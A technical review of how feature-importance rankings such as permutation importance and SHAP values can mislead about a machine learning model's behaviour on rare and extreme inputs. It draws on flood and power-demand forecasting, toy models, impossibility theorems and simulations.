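# Validating feature-importance explanations of machine learning models on rare and extreme inputs

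## What feature-importance rankings measure and what counts as an extreme input

A feature-importance explanation scores how strongly a machine learning model's output depends on each of its inputs. The model is a function fitted to past data. It takes a list of numbers, called features, such as yesterday's rainfall or the hour of the day, and returns a prediction, such as tomorrow's river flow. Many modern models combine their features in so many steps that nobody can follow the whole calculation, so analysts rank the features by score and check whether the order makes sense. They usually compute the scores over all the data, most of which describe ordinary conditions, but the most important predictions are often about rare conditions.

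*Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England* (2026) gives a typical feature-importance ranking. Recent demand has by far the largest influence on the forecast, and city temperatures rank prominently after it. Portland's average temperature leads the weather features, with an average effect of 2,343 MWh. Extreme cold raises the forecast most, which makes sense in a region where heating drives the winter peaks. But in the coldest storm on record, the model could forecast too little demand. It was built with CatBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, and each tree gives the same output for every temperature below its lowest threshold. Below the lowest threshold in all the trees, further cold adds nothing to the forecast. Recent demand may still raise it, so the shortfall could be small or large, and a grid operator cannot tell which from the ranking.

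Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) measured a limit of this kind in flood forecasting. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, they trained an LSTM, a neural network that carries a running memory through a time series, on 196 Swiss river basins. On ordinary test years, its median Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency was 0.84, against 0.50 for an established hydrological model. On this score, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting the average flow. The team then replaced observed heavy rainfall with the amounts that Swiss meteorologists expect once in 50, 100 or 300 years. They calculated that the network cannot predict a flow above 73 mm per day (the depth of water spread over the basin), although its training data include a flow of 183 mm. As the storms grew, the network converted a smaller share of the rain into predicted river flow.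 Rainfall could correctly rank as this network's most important input despite the limit on the flow it can predict.

### Permutation importance and SHAP values

Permutation importance is a change in error. Breiman, in *Random Forests* (2001), introduced it for collections of decision trees that vote on an answer. His procedure shuffles one feature's values across the examples, so that each example receives a value from elsewhere in the data, and reruns the model with everything else left alone. If the error rises, the model was relying on that feature. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, write the general version as

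$$VI_j=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[L\big(y_i,f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big)-L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ holds the features of example $i$, $y_i$ is the true outcome, $L$ measures the error, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is $x_i$ with feature $j$ shuffled. Dividing by $N$ gives the average rise in error per example.

A feature can score high even if it adds little information beyond what other features provide. Breiman found an example in a diabetes dataset, where variable 2 scored highest, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest that used only variable 2 had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 lowered the error only to 29.4%, because the two variables carry some of the same information. Adding variable 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%.

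SHAP values (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) explain one prediction at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built them on the Shapley formula, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players. The calculation starts from a baseline, the average prediction, and reveals the features one by one, recording how far the expected prediction moves each time. Since the order of revealing can matter, the formula averages over all orders:

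$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\left[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\right],\qquad v(S)=E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$$

$F$ is the set of all $M$ features, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The baseline and the SHAP values add up exactly to the model's prediction, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

A toy river model with two features illustrates both measures. It predicts flow as 1 + 0.5 × rain + 0.4 × snowmelt, all in mm per day, and fits four days of data exactly.

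| Day | Rain | Snowmelt | Predicted flow | SHAP value of rain | SHAP value of snowmelt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | −5 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 5.0 | −5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 4 | 30 | 8 | 19.2 | 10 | 1.2 |

For a linear model whose features are treated as independent, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Rain averages 10 and snowmelt 5, so the baseline prediction is 8. On day 4, rain's SHAP value is 0.5 × (30 − 10) = 10 and snowmelt's is 0.4 × (8 − 5) = 1.2. Adding these to the baseline gives the model's prediction, 8 + 10 + 1.2 = 19.2.

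For permutation importance, one possible shuffle swaps the rain values of days 1 and 4 and leaves the other two days unchanged. One prediction rises by 15 and the other falls by 15, which raises the mean squared error from 0 to 112.5. By a result that Hooker and Mentch give for linear models fitted by least squares, the average rise over all possible shuffles is 75 for rain and 5.44 for snowmelt, so rain ranks first on this measure too.

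Each row of SHAP values in the table is a local attribution, meaning a set of scores that explain the output for a single input. Global importance is one score per feature, averaged over a whole dataset. Permutation importance is global in this sense from the start. To get a global ranking out of SHAP values, analysts drop the signs and average down each column,

$$I_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\phi_{j}(x_i)\right|$$

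as Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, do for power demand in Texas. In the toy example rain scores (5 + 5 + 0 + 10) / 4 = 5 and snowmelt scores 1.6. The two dry days contribute as much to rain's score as the storm does.

The order of features also depends on the ranking method. *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1* (Flora, Potvin and colleagues, 2022) applied several methods to models of severe storms and freezing roads. On average, two methods agreed on six of the top ten features, but gave the same rank to only two or three of them. Anyone judging a ranking as evidence therefore needs to know which method and data produced it.

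### Extreme inputs, extreme predictions and extreme outcomes

The tail of a distribution is its rare, extreme part, and the bulk is everything else. A forecasting problem has several distributions, so "the model in the tail" can refer to any of them. In the Swiss study, an extreme input would be daily rainfall above the training-data maximum of 234 mm. An extreme prediction is an unusually high or low model output. An extreme outcome is a real event, such as the 183 mm of runoff in the Chli Schliere stream in August 2005.

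Extreme rainfall, extreme flow and extreme predicted flow don't always occur on the same days. Moderate rain on soaked ground can cause a flood, while a violent storm over dry soil may leave the river fairly low. The Swiss network cannot predict flow above 73 mm, so searching its output for days above 100 mm will find none, regardless of the actual flow. Reporting feature importance "for extreme events" therefore requires choosing one of these three kinds of extreme, and the choice changes which days enter the average.

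The choice of where the tail begins can also change which model performs better. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review of 73 studies, separates extremes that have precedents in the training data from events that break the record. A heatwave at the 99th percentile may have many analogues in several decades of data, but a record-breaking one has none. In one comparison from the review, data-driven weather models mostly beat the leading European physics-based forecast over all cases but lost to it on record-breaking events. They generally underestimated how often records fell and by how much. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with tails, makes the cut-off explicit. Its estimators use only the observations above a chosen threshold, as *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026)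 explains. A low threshold biases the estimate by including ordinary cases, while a high one leaves so few cases that the estimate becomes unstable.

An input can also be rare without containing any extreme values. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a medical dataset that records sex and pregnancy: "male" and "pregnant" are both common entries, but no patient has both. In a river basin, a mild day and a deep snowpack may each be unremarkable, but heavy rain has hardly ever fallen on a deep snowpack on a mild day. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how few such combinations a record can cover. If six quantities describe the state of a basin and each falls into one of ten ranges, there are a million combinations, and 40 years of daily data (14,610 days) can include at most 1.5% of them. Many of the others would never occur in nature, so the figure overstates the practical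 gap. But it shows why checking that each feature lies within its historical range is weak protection. A model can be extrapolating, meaning predicting where there is little or no training data, even when each of its inputs looks normal.

The same problem arises inside the explanation methods, because shuffling a feature can produce combinations of values that were absent from the model's training data. The alternative is conditional replacement, which swaps a feature's value for one that is plausible given the other features. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ using conditional replacement, although several of their approximations treat the features as independent to simplify the calculation. Direct experiments can also create unfamiliar combinations. Baste and colleagues changed the rainfall but left temperature and sunshine as they were. To limit the mismatch, they did this only on days that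 had already been very wet. They concede that this does not fully separate the effect of an extreme storm from the effect of an unfamiliar combination.

### Faithfulness, correctness and what a reader can learn

A reader who uses a feature-importance ranking to judge whether a model is safe to use in a record storm is conflating three questions: whether the ranking faithfully describes how the model behaves on extreme inputs, whether the model's predictions are correct on those inputs, and whether the ranking provides evidence about either.

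Faithfulness means that an explanation correctly describes what the model does, whether the model is right or wrong. A flat version of the toy river model matches the original up to 30 mm of rain, but above that its predicted flow stops increasing with rain. On a day with 200 mm of rain and 8 mm of snowmelt, the original predicts a flow of 104.2 mm and the flat version predicts 19.2 mm. Measured against the same four days, the flat version's SHAP values are 10 for rain and 1.2 for snowmelt, which add up to 19.2 with the baseline of 8. These values describe the flat model correctly, even if the actual flow is about 100 mm and the prediction is far too low. An explanation can also misdescribe a model whose forecast turns out to be accurate.

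Checking whether a model is right in the tail requires comparing its predictions with real events or known physics, and the results vary even within one design. *Accelerating HEC-RAS* (2025) describes a river model for the Mississippi below Vicksburg that severely underpredicted the historic 2011 flood when trained on only part of the data from 2002 and 2008, but could generalize to that larger flood when trained on all the data from those two years. In *High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks* (2020), an LSTM extrapolated well to Hurricane Harvey, given suitable training and a good choice of rain gauges. That study also scored the importance of each gauge, but the evidence for extrapolation came from comparing predicted and observed flows.

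Good scores on ordinary days do not show that a model handles extreme inputs correctly. Li and colleagues fitted a simple hydrological model that loses 15% of its water, and it still reached a Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.93. They also tested the published version of an LSTM from the research behind a global flood-forecasting system. When they increased a storm's rainfall in steps to ten times that of the largest storm in the record, the network predicted 35 mm of extra runoff from 526 mm of added rain, about 7%. The simulated basin's soil could hold only 320 mm, so it could not have absorbed all 526 mm.

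The two toy models agree on all four days in the table, so they have the same SHAP values, permutation importance and ranking. A reader who sees only the ranking cannot choose between them. Real datasets are larger and sometimes include a few extreme days, so the toy case proves only that a ranking can fail to distinguish models that differ on such days.

Some researchers, but not all, treat a plausible ranking as a reason for trust. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction*, call explanation techniques essential for raising trust in forecasts, and Lundberg and Lee write that correct interpretation brings "appropriate user trust".

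Others accept the goal but want to fix the methods. Hooker and Mentch would replace plain shuffling with conditional replacement, retraining without the feature, or a simpler model that imitates the original.

According to Flora and colleagues, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin prefers to restrict a model's form from the start so that people can read it directly. They reply that an explanation must simplify to be understandable, and that meteorologists also simplify when they reason with conceptual models instead of the full equations of fluid motion.

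Li and colleagues propose testing behaviour instead, by changing one input, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the output responds as physics requires. They acknowledge that their basin and weather are synthetic and that the LSTM relied on stand-in values for some inputs, so a failure may mean that the model learned the physics wrongly or only that the test setting was far from its training data.

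## What a ranking averaged over all inputs can imply about rare ones

If a dataset included a few record storms, the flat river model and the original would have different scores, but the difference might be small. A global score weights every day equally, and record storms are a tiny share of days.

### How much of a global score can come from the tail

Suppose the tail makes up a share $p$ of the data. The dividing line can run through inputs, predictions or outcomes, as long as every case falls on one side of it. If feature $j$ has an average score of $T_j$ in the tail and $B_j$ in the bulk, its global importance is

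$$I_j=p\,T_j+(1-p)\,B_j$$

Mean absolute SHAP values are never negative, so $B_j$ is at least zero, and

$$T_j=\frac{I_j-(1-p)B_j}{p}\;\le\;\frac{I_j}{p}$$

If the tail makes up 1% of inputs, a feature's importance there can be up to 100 times its global score. A kind of day that comes once in a century makes up about 1/36,500 of all days, so the limit is about 36,500 times the global score, which is too high to rule out anything of practical interest.

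In one common case, the ceiling on $T_j$ drops by half, to $I_j/(2p)$. When the features are independent, each feature's SHAP values average to zero over the data, so positive and negative values each contribute half of the mean absolute score. If a feature's SHAP values in the tail all have the same sign, they can contribute at most half of its score. The storm day in the toy river data reaches this limit exactly. Rain has a global score of 5 and the storm day is a quarter of the data, so the limit is 5 / (2 × 0.25) = 10, which is rain's SHAP value on that day.

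A feature's global score sets no useful lower bound on its importance in the tail. A feature that ranks first overall can have no effect there. If the tail holds 1% of inputs, the feature's score on the other 99% need only be about 1% higher than its global score to make up the difference.

Permutation importance can be split in the same way because it is an average of changes in error over examples. The upper bound on a feature's average importance for rare inputs is looser, however, because shuffling the feature sometimes lowers the error, so the average over common inputs can be negative.

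Analysts can avoid the averaging by using local scores. One reason to do so, given in *LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026), is that very different local patterns can have the same population average. But even a ranking computed on the tail alone leaves many questions unanswered.

### A model that reverses in the tail

As an illustration, take a model with two independent features, each following a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1):

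$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+5\max(x_2-c,\,0),\qquad c=2.326$$

The constant $c$ is the 99th percentile of $x_2$, so $x_2$ has no effect on the output for 99% of inputs. Above $c$, each further unit of $x_2$ adds 5 to the output.

When a model is a sum of one-feature terms and the features are independent, each feature's SHAP value is its term minus that term's average. The first term averages zero, so the SHAP value of $x_1$ is $x_1$, with a mean absolute value of 0.80. The second term averages 0.017, so the SHAP value of $x_2$ is −0.017 on the ordinary 99% of inputs and $5(x_2-c)-0.017$ on the rest.

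| Score | Inputs included | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | All | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | $x_2>c$ | 0.80 | 1.68 |
| Permutation importance (rise in mean squared error) | All | 2.00 | 0.11 |
| Permutation importance (rise in mean squared error) | $x_2>c$ | 2.00 | 5.29 |

The permutation scores assume that real outcomes follow the model exactly. On both measures, $x_1$ scores far higher than $x_2$ over all inputs, but $x_2$ scores well above $x_1$ on inputs where $x_2$ exceeds $c$. An analyst who saw only the global ranking might drop $x_2$ to simplify the model.

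Ranking the features on the tail alone would prevent that mistake, but it would not show the direction of a feature's effect. If the plus sign in the model were changed to a minus, every SHAP value of $x_2$ would change sign, while all four mean absolute SHAP scores would stay the same because they ignore sign. The model's response to $x_2$ would be reversed: at $x_1=0$ and $x_2=3$, the original model returns 3.37 and the flipped one returns −3.37. If $x_2$ were rainfall and the output a river level, the flipped model would predict that the river falls in heavy rain.

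Signed SHAP values would show the flip, and many analysts plot them, but they might not show where the response levels off. A model that replaces the rising term with a single step, adding 1.70 whenever $x_2$ exceeds $c$, has the same mean absolute SHAP scores to two decimals, both over all inputs and in the tail. Its SHAP values in the tail are also positive. Yet at $x_2=5$ the rising term adds 13.4 to the output, while the step adds only 1.7. The Swiss flood network had this kind of fault, since its output levelled off at a ceiling.

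Permutation importance detects the flip if the data include real outcomes from the tail. If those outcomes follow the first model, shuffling $x_2$ raises the first model's mean squared error by 0.11 and lowers the flipped model's by the same amount, because the flipped model would predict better without its $x_2$ term. Ordinary accuracy also reveals the flip, since the flipped model explains only about 80% of the variance in the outcomes. If the test data contain no case with $x_2$ above $c$, the two models make identical predictions and neither check can distinguish them.

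### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A local attribution for one extreme input avoids averaging over cases, but for complex models it doesn't guarantee that someone who sees only the scores can work out how the model would respond if one feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024). For example, the scores may not show whether the output rises or falls as rainfall increases from today's value.

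Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A complete method produces scores that add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over a baseline, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a baseline input to the input being explained. Permutation importance is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it.

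The theorem also requires continuous inputs and a flexible class of models. For any behaviour of interest near the chosen input, the class must contain a model that behaves that way there and is a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not. The baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood under study, though a single training example is enough.

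Bilodeau and colleagues set the task up as a statistical test between two behaviours, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it when the second is true. Both take the worst case over all models in the class that fit the hypothesis. For any rule that uses only the scores, they proved that

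$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on each, and always rejecting the first hypothesis achieves 0 and 1, respectively. This is what "no better than random guessing" means in the theorem. The theorem is about what can be guaranteed. Many models have SHAP values that point the right way, but a user cannot tell from the scores alone whether their model is one of them.

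The proof is easiest to follow with one feature, where completeness forces the score to equal $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$ over the baseline. A function can have any shape near $x$ and still get any chosen score, because raising or lowering it far from $x$ changes the average. A function that rises near $x$ and one that falls there can therefore both score zero. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features.

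The flat river model shows a mild version of this on a rare input. Rain's SHAP value on the 200 mm day is large and positive, but more rain would not raise the forecast. That value compares the storm with ordinary days, whereas a flood forecaster also needs to know what a bigger storm would do.

Worst cases may be unusual, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For simple curves of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, they proved that under mild conditions on the baseline, the score and the slope at $x=1$ have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For randomly chosen test examples, they changed one feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the model's output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random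 guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods based on local slopes did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but were also no better than guessing on images. The test examples were not selected for being rare, so the experiments show that the problem occurs in ordinary trained networks, but not whether it is worse for rare inputs.

What they recommend is to run the model many times. Suppose a user wants to know whether a feature affects the output anywhere in an interval of width $\delta$, and counts an effect only if it reaches $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that the output cannot change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature. The user draws $n$ values at random from the interval, runs the model on each, and reports an effect if any of the outputs moves enough. This test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

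$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With $L=1$, a 5% change in the feature and a threshold of 1% in the output, five runs are enough to detect an effect at least 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features require roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%.

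The user can place the interval anywhere, including beyond the largest storm on record. One run at $x_2=3$ is enough to distinguish the two versions of the toy model. However, the formula requires $L$, which users of a large network rarely know, and no finite $L$ holds for tree models because their outputs jump at thresholds. Repeated runs also show only how the model behaves, not whether its predictions are correct.

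### Whether SHAP values identify the features that matter

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang, who study explanation with the tools of formal logic, object to SHAP on different grounds. They argue that SHAP values can mislead even on models small enough to check by hand. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give an example with two yes/no features. One version of it has these outputs:

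| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the model's outputs turns it into a classifier with classes numbered −1, 2 and 3, and doubles the SHAP values without changing their order.

When both features are 1, feature 1 alone guarantees the output, because the output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. The objectors call a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of features whose values guarantee the output. Here the only such set contains just feature 1, so feature 2 is irrelevant.

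SHAP ranks the two features in the opposite order. If all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Revealing feature 1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and revealing it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These changes of +0.25 and −0.25 average to 0, which is feature 1's score. Revealing feature 2 first adds 0.5 and revealing it second adds nothing, so its score is the average, 0.25.

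A reader who takes a SHAP score of zero to mean "this feature played no part" will be wrong, even though the score is calculated correctly. SHAP values measure changes in expected output, and learning that feature 2 equals 1 does raise the expected output. They don't test which features guarantee a result.

Another reply is that such models are contrived. The objectors have answered with general methods for constructing them. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) gives a recipe for classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has the largest SHAP value, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the objection to models with continuous inputs and outputs. These constructions prove that misleading scores are possible in many kinds of model, but they don't establish how often training on real data produces a model with such scores.

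The objectors would keep the Shapley formula. Marques-Silva and colleagues blame the expected prediction, which SHAP feeds into the formula, and replace it with a quantity based on logic. For instance, a set of features could count as 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it does not. In the small example, feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. However, such scores can be slow to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Any score that always gives zero to irrelevant features has the same difficulty.

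Relevance and SHAP treat rare inputs very differently. Relevance is based on guarantees, which must hold for every possible value of the other features, however unlikely. In the model with the 1% tail, $x_2$ is relevant on every ordinary day because an extreme value would change the output. Its SHAP value on the same days is −0.017. For someone worried about rare events, relevance is the safer warning, but it doesn't show how large or how likely the change would be.

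### Why equally accurate models can differ in the tail

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed model, but the same data and training procedure can produce many different models, and a developer usually keeps one. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. These models can behave very differently when conditions change. Because neither training nor testing distinguishes between them, an arbitrary choice such as the random starting point can determine which behaviour the user gets.

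These differences can easily go unnoticed on rare inputs, which contribute little to average error. If real outcomes follow the toy model, changing its slope above $c$ from 5 to $b$ gives a mean squared error of about $0.0021\,(b-5)^2$. A developer who tolerates an error of 0.053, around 5% of the variance in the outcomes, would accept any slope from 0 to 10. At $x_2=4$, the second term of these models ranges from 0 to 16.7, while the correct value is 8.4.

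Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed reporting this kind of spread with a measure called model class reliance. It is the range of a feature's permutation importance across all the models in a chosen class that predict nearly as well as the best one. A wide range means that a feature's importance in one model may only reflect which model the developer happened to keep.

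For the models with slopes from 0 to 10, the permutation importance of $x_2$ ranges from 0 to 0.21, while that of $x_1$ is always 2. The range correctly shows that some good models ignore $x_2$. But $x_1$ ranks first in all of them, so a reader could easily conclude that the models agree on what matters. Model class reliance accounts for the choice of model but still averages over inputs. To learn about the tail, an analyst would have to compute the range on tail cases, and 1,000 test examples with a 1% tail would include about ten.

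The order of the features can change too. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that equally good models can rank strongly correlated features in opposite orders, because a model can use either feature in place of the other. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. They recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the order is unclear. Their preprint warrants some caution because it describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. Its basic point about correlated features is consistent with Breiman's diabetes example, in which two variables carried some of the same information.

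Correlated features matter more on rare inputs than their shared ranking suggests. Suppose two rain gauges have always agreed, and one model relies on the first and another on the second. The models' forecasts match while the gauges agree, but could be far apart in a violent local storm that hits only one gauge.

### What a global ranking still establishes

A clearly positive permutation score shows that the model uses the feature somewhere. A global ranking can therefore expose a model that depends on something it should not, such as a patient's record number. A large SHAP value computed with conditional replacement does not show that the model uses the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier work in which features that the model ignores received large values because they were correlated with features it uses.

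A permutation ranking also shows which input the model would perform worst without, on average. This helps when planning for a broken sensor, but the same sensor may not matter most in a storm.

Low scores are harder to use. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example of a two-feature model where all the data lie on a ring. The output depends on feature 1, yet feature 1's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. The standard calculation mixes feature values from different examples, so it runs the model at points off the ring, and the outputs there can cancel the effect exactly.

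Their remedy is to shuffle every column of the data independently before computing the SHAP values, so that the average includes the unfamiliar combinations as well. A score of zero over all the combinations that shuffling can produce then does prove that the model can do without the feature. For small scores they proved a weaker result. If the output lies between 0 and 1, the model has $d$ features, and the score over the shuffled distribution is at most $\varepsilon$, then some function $g$ that does not use the feature satisfies

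$$E\left[(f(X)-g(X))^2\right]\le d^2\varepsilon$$

This guarantee is also an average, so the bound from the start of the section applies to it. With ten features and a score of 0.0001, the right-hand side is 0.01. If the disagreement is all in 1% of the shuffled cases, the mean squared difference there can be as high as 1, the full range of the output. Dropping the feature would therefore be harmless on average but could still ruin the predictions in the tail. The shuffled data also contain no feature values beyond the recorded extremes, so the result doesn't apply to a storm larger than any in the record.

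A ranking is much more useful when the reader already knows something about the form of the model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the models a user considers possible and keep those that match the prediction for one input. They call an explanation of that prediction informative if keeping only the models that also match the explanation leaves a less complex set, measured by how well the set can fit random labels. By this definition, SHAP values are uninformative when the model could be any decision tree, but informative when the user knows that the tree is shallow.

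SHAP values are enough to recover a model's weights if the reader knows that the model is linear. In the river model, the storm day's SHAP value for rain is 10 and that day's rain was 20 mm above average, so the reader can divide 10 by 20 to get rain's weight of 0.5. Together with snowmelt's weight, this gives the correct model output of 104.2 mm for the 200 mm storm. The flat version has the same SHAP values, so the reader has to learn that the model is linear from another source, such as its published equation or a run of the model at 200 mm.

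## Simulations that test attribution methods where data are sparse

A toy model can expose a misleading score because anyone can check the score against the model's formula. Simulations apply the same check on a larger scale. Researchers choose a formula, generate data from it, train a model on the data, and compare each feature's score with the value the formula implies. They can also choose where the data are sparse, which they can't do with records of real storms.

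### How shuffling creates inputs that never occur

Suppose two features each range from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.9, so a high value of one nearly always comes with a high value of the other. One training example is (0.10, 0.15). To score the first feature, an analyst keeps the 0.15 and replaces the 0.10 with a value from another row, say 0.95. The model then predicts the outcome for (0.95, 0.15), which is far from anything in its training data. The analyst compares that prediction with the original example's outcome, and the error goes into the first feature's score. The score therefore depends partly on how the model extrapolates, which may have little to do with how it uses the feature on real inputs.

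Shuffling one of two correlated features often pairs values that rarely occur together in the original data. Hooker and Mentch linked their correlated features with a Gaussian copula, which copies the dependence between two correlated normal variables but lets each feature keep its own distribution. At a correlation of 0.9, the two values differ by more than 0.5 in fewer than 0.3% of the original pairs, but in 25% of the shuffled pairs.

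To see what a random forest does with these pairs, they generated 200 points in which the outcome was the first feature plus a little noise, so the second feature had no effect. Where there were data, the forest's predictions followed the first feature, but in the empty corners they depended on both. A decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training examples in the same box as the input, so a box that covers an empty corner must extend until it reaches some data. Some boxes extend towards the low end of the data and others towards the high end. Changing only the second feature can therefore change the forest's prediction a lot, which gives that feature a positive importance score even though it has no effect on the outcome.

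Neural networks went wrong in a different way. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data of this kind, the networks' predictions varied much more in the empty corners than near the data. This variation also increases the error after shuffling, which makes the shuffled feature appear more important.

### What happened to the ranks

Their main simulation has ten features and a formula that fixes the correct order:

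$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5\,x_7+0.8\,x_8+1.2\,x_9+1.5\,x_{10}+\varepsilon$$

Every feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. Only $x_1$ and $x_2$ can be correlated. In each run, Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 observations and trained a random forest, a neural network and a linear model on them. They averaged the ranks over 50 runs (one of their captions says 10).

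With no correlation, all three kinds of model ranked the features by their coefficients, with $x_1$ to $x_5$ tied. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger coefficient. The linear models kept the correct order, because a linear formula that fits the data also gives the right output in the empty corners.

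Extra observations mostly fall where there are already data, and adding them only partly solved the problem. In a variant with 100 to 5,000 observations, weak correlation inflated the ranks of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in small samples but not in large ones. Under strong correlation, the inflation shrank as the sample grew but remained at 5,000 observations.

Hooker and Mentch published a journal version with Zhou in 2021. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version reached the same conclusion about correlated features. Borgonovo and colleagues reran the simulation using the same formula, 2,000 observations and 50 repetitions, and their results agreed only in part. Their forests inflated the importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$, but their neural networks scored both features about as they would without correlation,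 probably because the networks had learned the formula almost perfectly. The networks' mean squared error on new data was about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise, so they probably extended the straight line correctly into the empty corners. Correlation between features can therefore make scores misleading, but the size of the distortion depends on how the model extrapolates.

Linear models can also produce distorted importance scores. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a regression with interaction terms (products of two features) to 506 records of Boston house values. Plain shuffling ranked ZN, a measure of residential zoning, first with a score of about 220. When they restricted the shuffled-in values to more plausible ones, ZN's score fell to 0.72. A random forest trained on the same data showed much less distortion. Its predictions are averages of house values in the training data,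 so they cannot fall outside the range of those values, whereas products of features can grow very large on unfamiliar inputs.

An analyst with real data has no formula to compare with, but can still measure how far shuffling moves the inputs from the training data. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, do this for random forests by computing the average distance between a shuffled input and the training examples that determine its prediction. They also add an independent column of random numbers and test whether shuffling a real feature produces larger distances than shuffling the random one. In one simulation, six of the eight features formed two correlated groups of three. Plain shuffling ranked the two independent features last, but a conditional method ranked them first, and the test flagged the correlated features. It also flagged two features that were the sine and cosine of the same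 random angle, which have zero correlation but depend on each other completely. With many features, all the distances become similar and the test stops working. Foote and Krizanc found that its warnings weakened as they increased the number of features from 10 to 250, with at most 150 observations.

### Ways to estimate plausible replacements

Conditional replacement avoids the empty corners, but it requires knowing which values are plausible given the other features. In the ten-feature simulation, the copula's formula gives this conditional distribution. With real data, researchers have to estimate it, and there are three main approaches.

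Subgroup methods divide the data into groups within which the feature hardly depends on the others, then shuffle the feature's values within each group. If the feature is temperature, the groups might be seasons. The groups must be narrow enough to remove the dependence but large enough to supply replacement values, and groups at the edges of the data may be unable to meet both requirements.

Methods that shuffle residuals first use a regression to predict the feature from the other features. The residual is the actual value minus this prediction. An analyst shuffles the residuals across the dataset and adds each one to the prediction for its new row. For example, if a cold day was 3 degrees warmer than predicted and its residual moves to a summer day with a prediction of 20 degrees, the summer day's replacement value is 23 degrees.

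Residual shuffling can still produce impossible values, such as a percentage above 100. To prevent this, Borgonovo and colleagues convert each feature to normal scores, which keep the order of the values but give them a normal distribution. They shuffle the residuals of these scores and convert the results back, so every replacement lies within the feature's observed range. They proved that the replacements have the right joint distribution if a Gaussian copula links the features. In their rerun of the ten-feature simulation, which meets this condition, the importance scores nearly matched the true conditional values for linear models and neural networks and varied more for forests.

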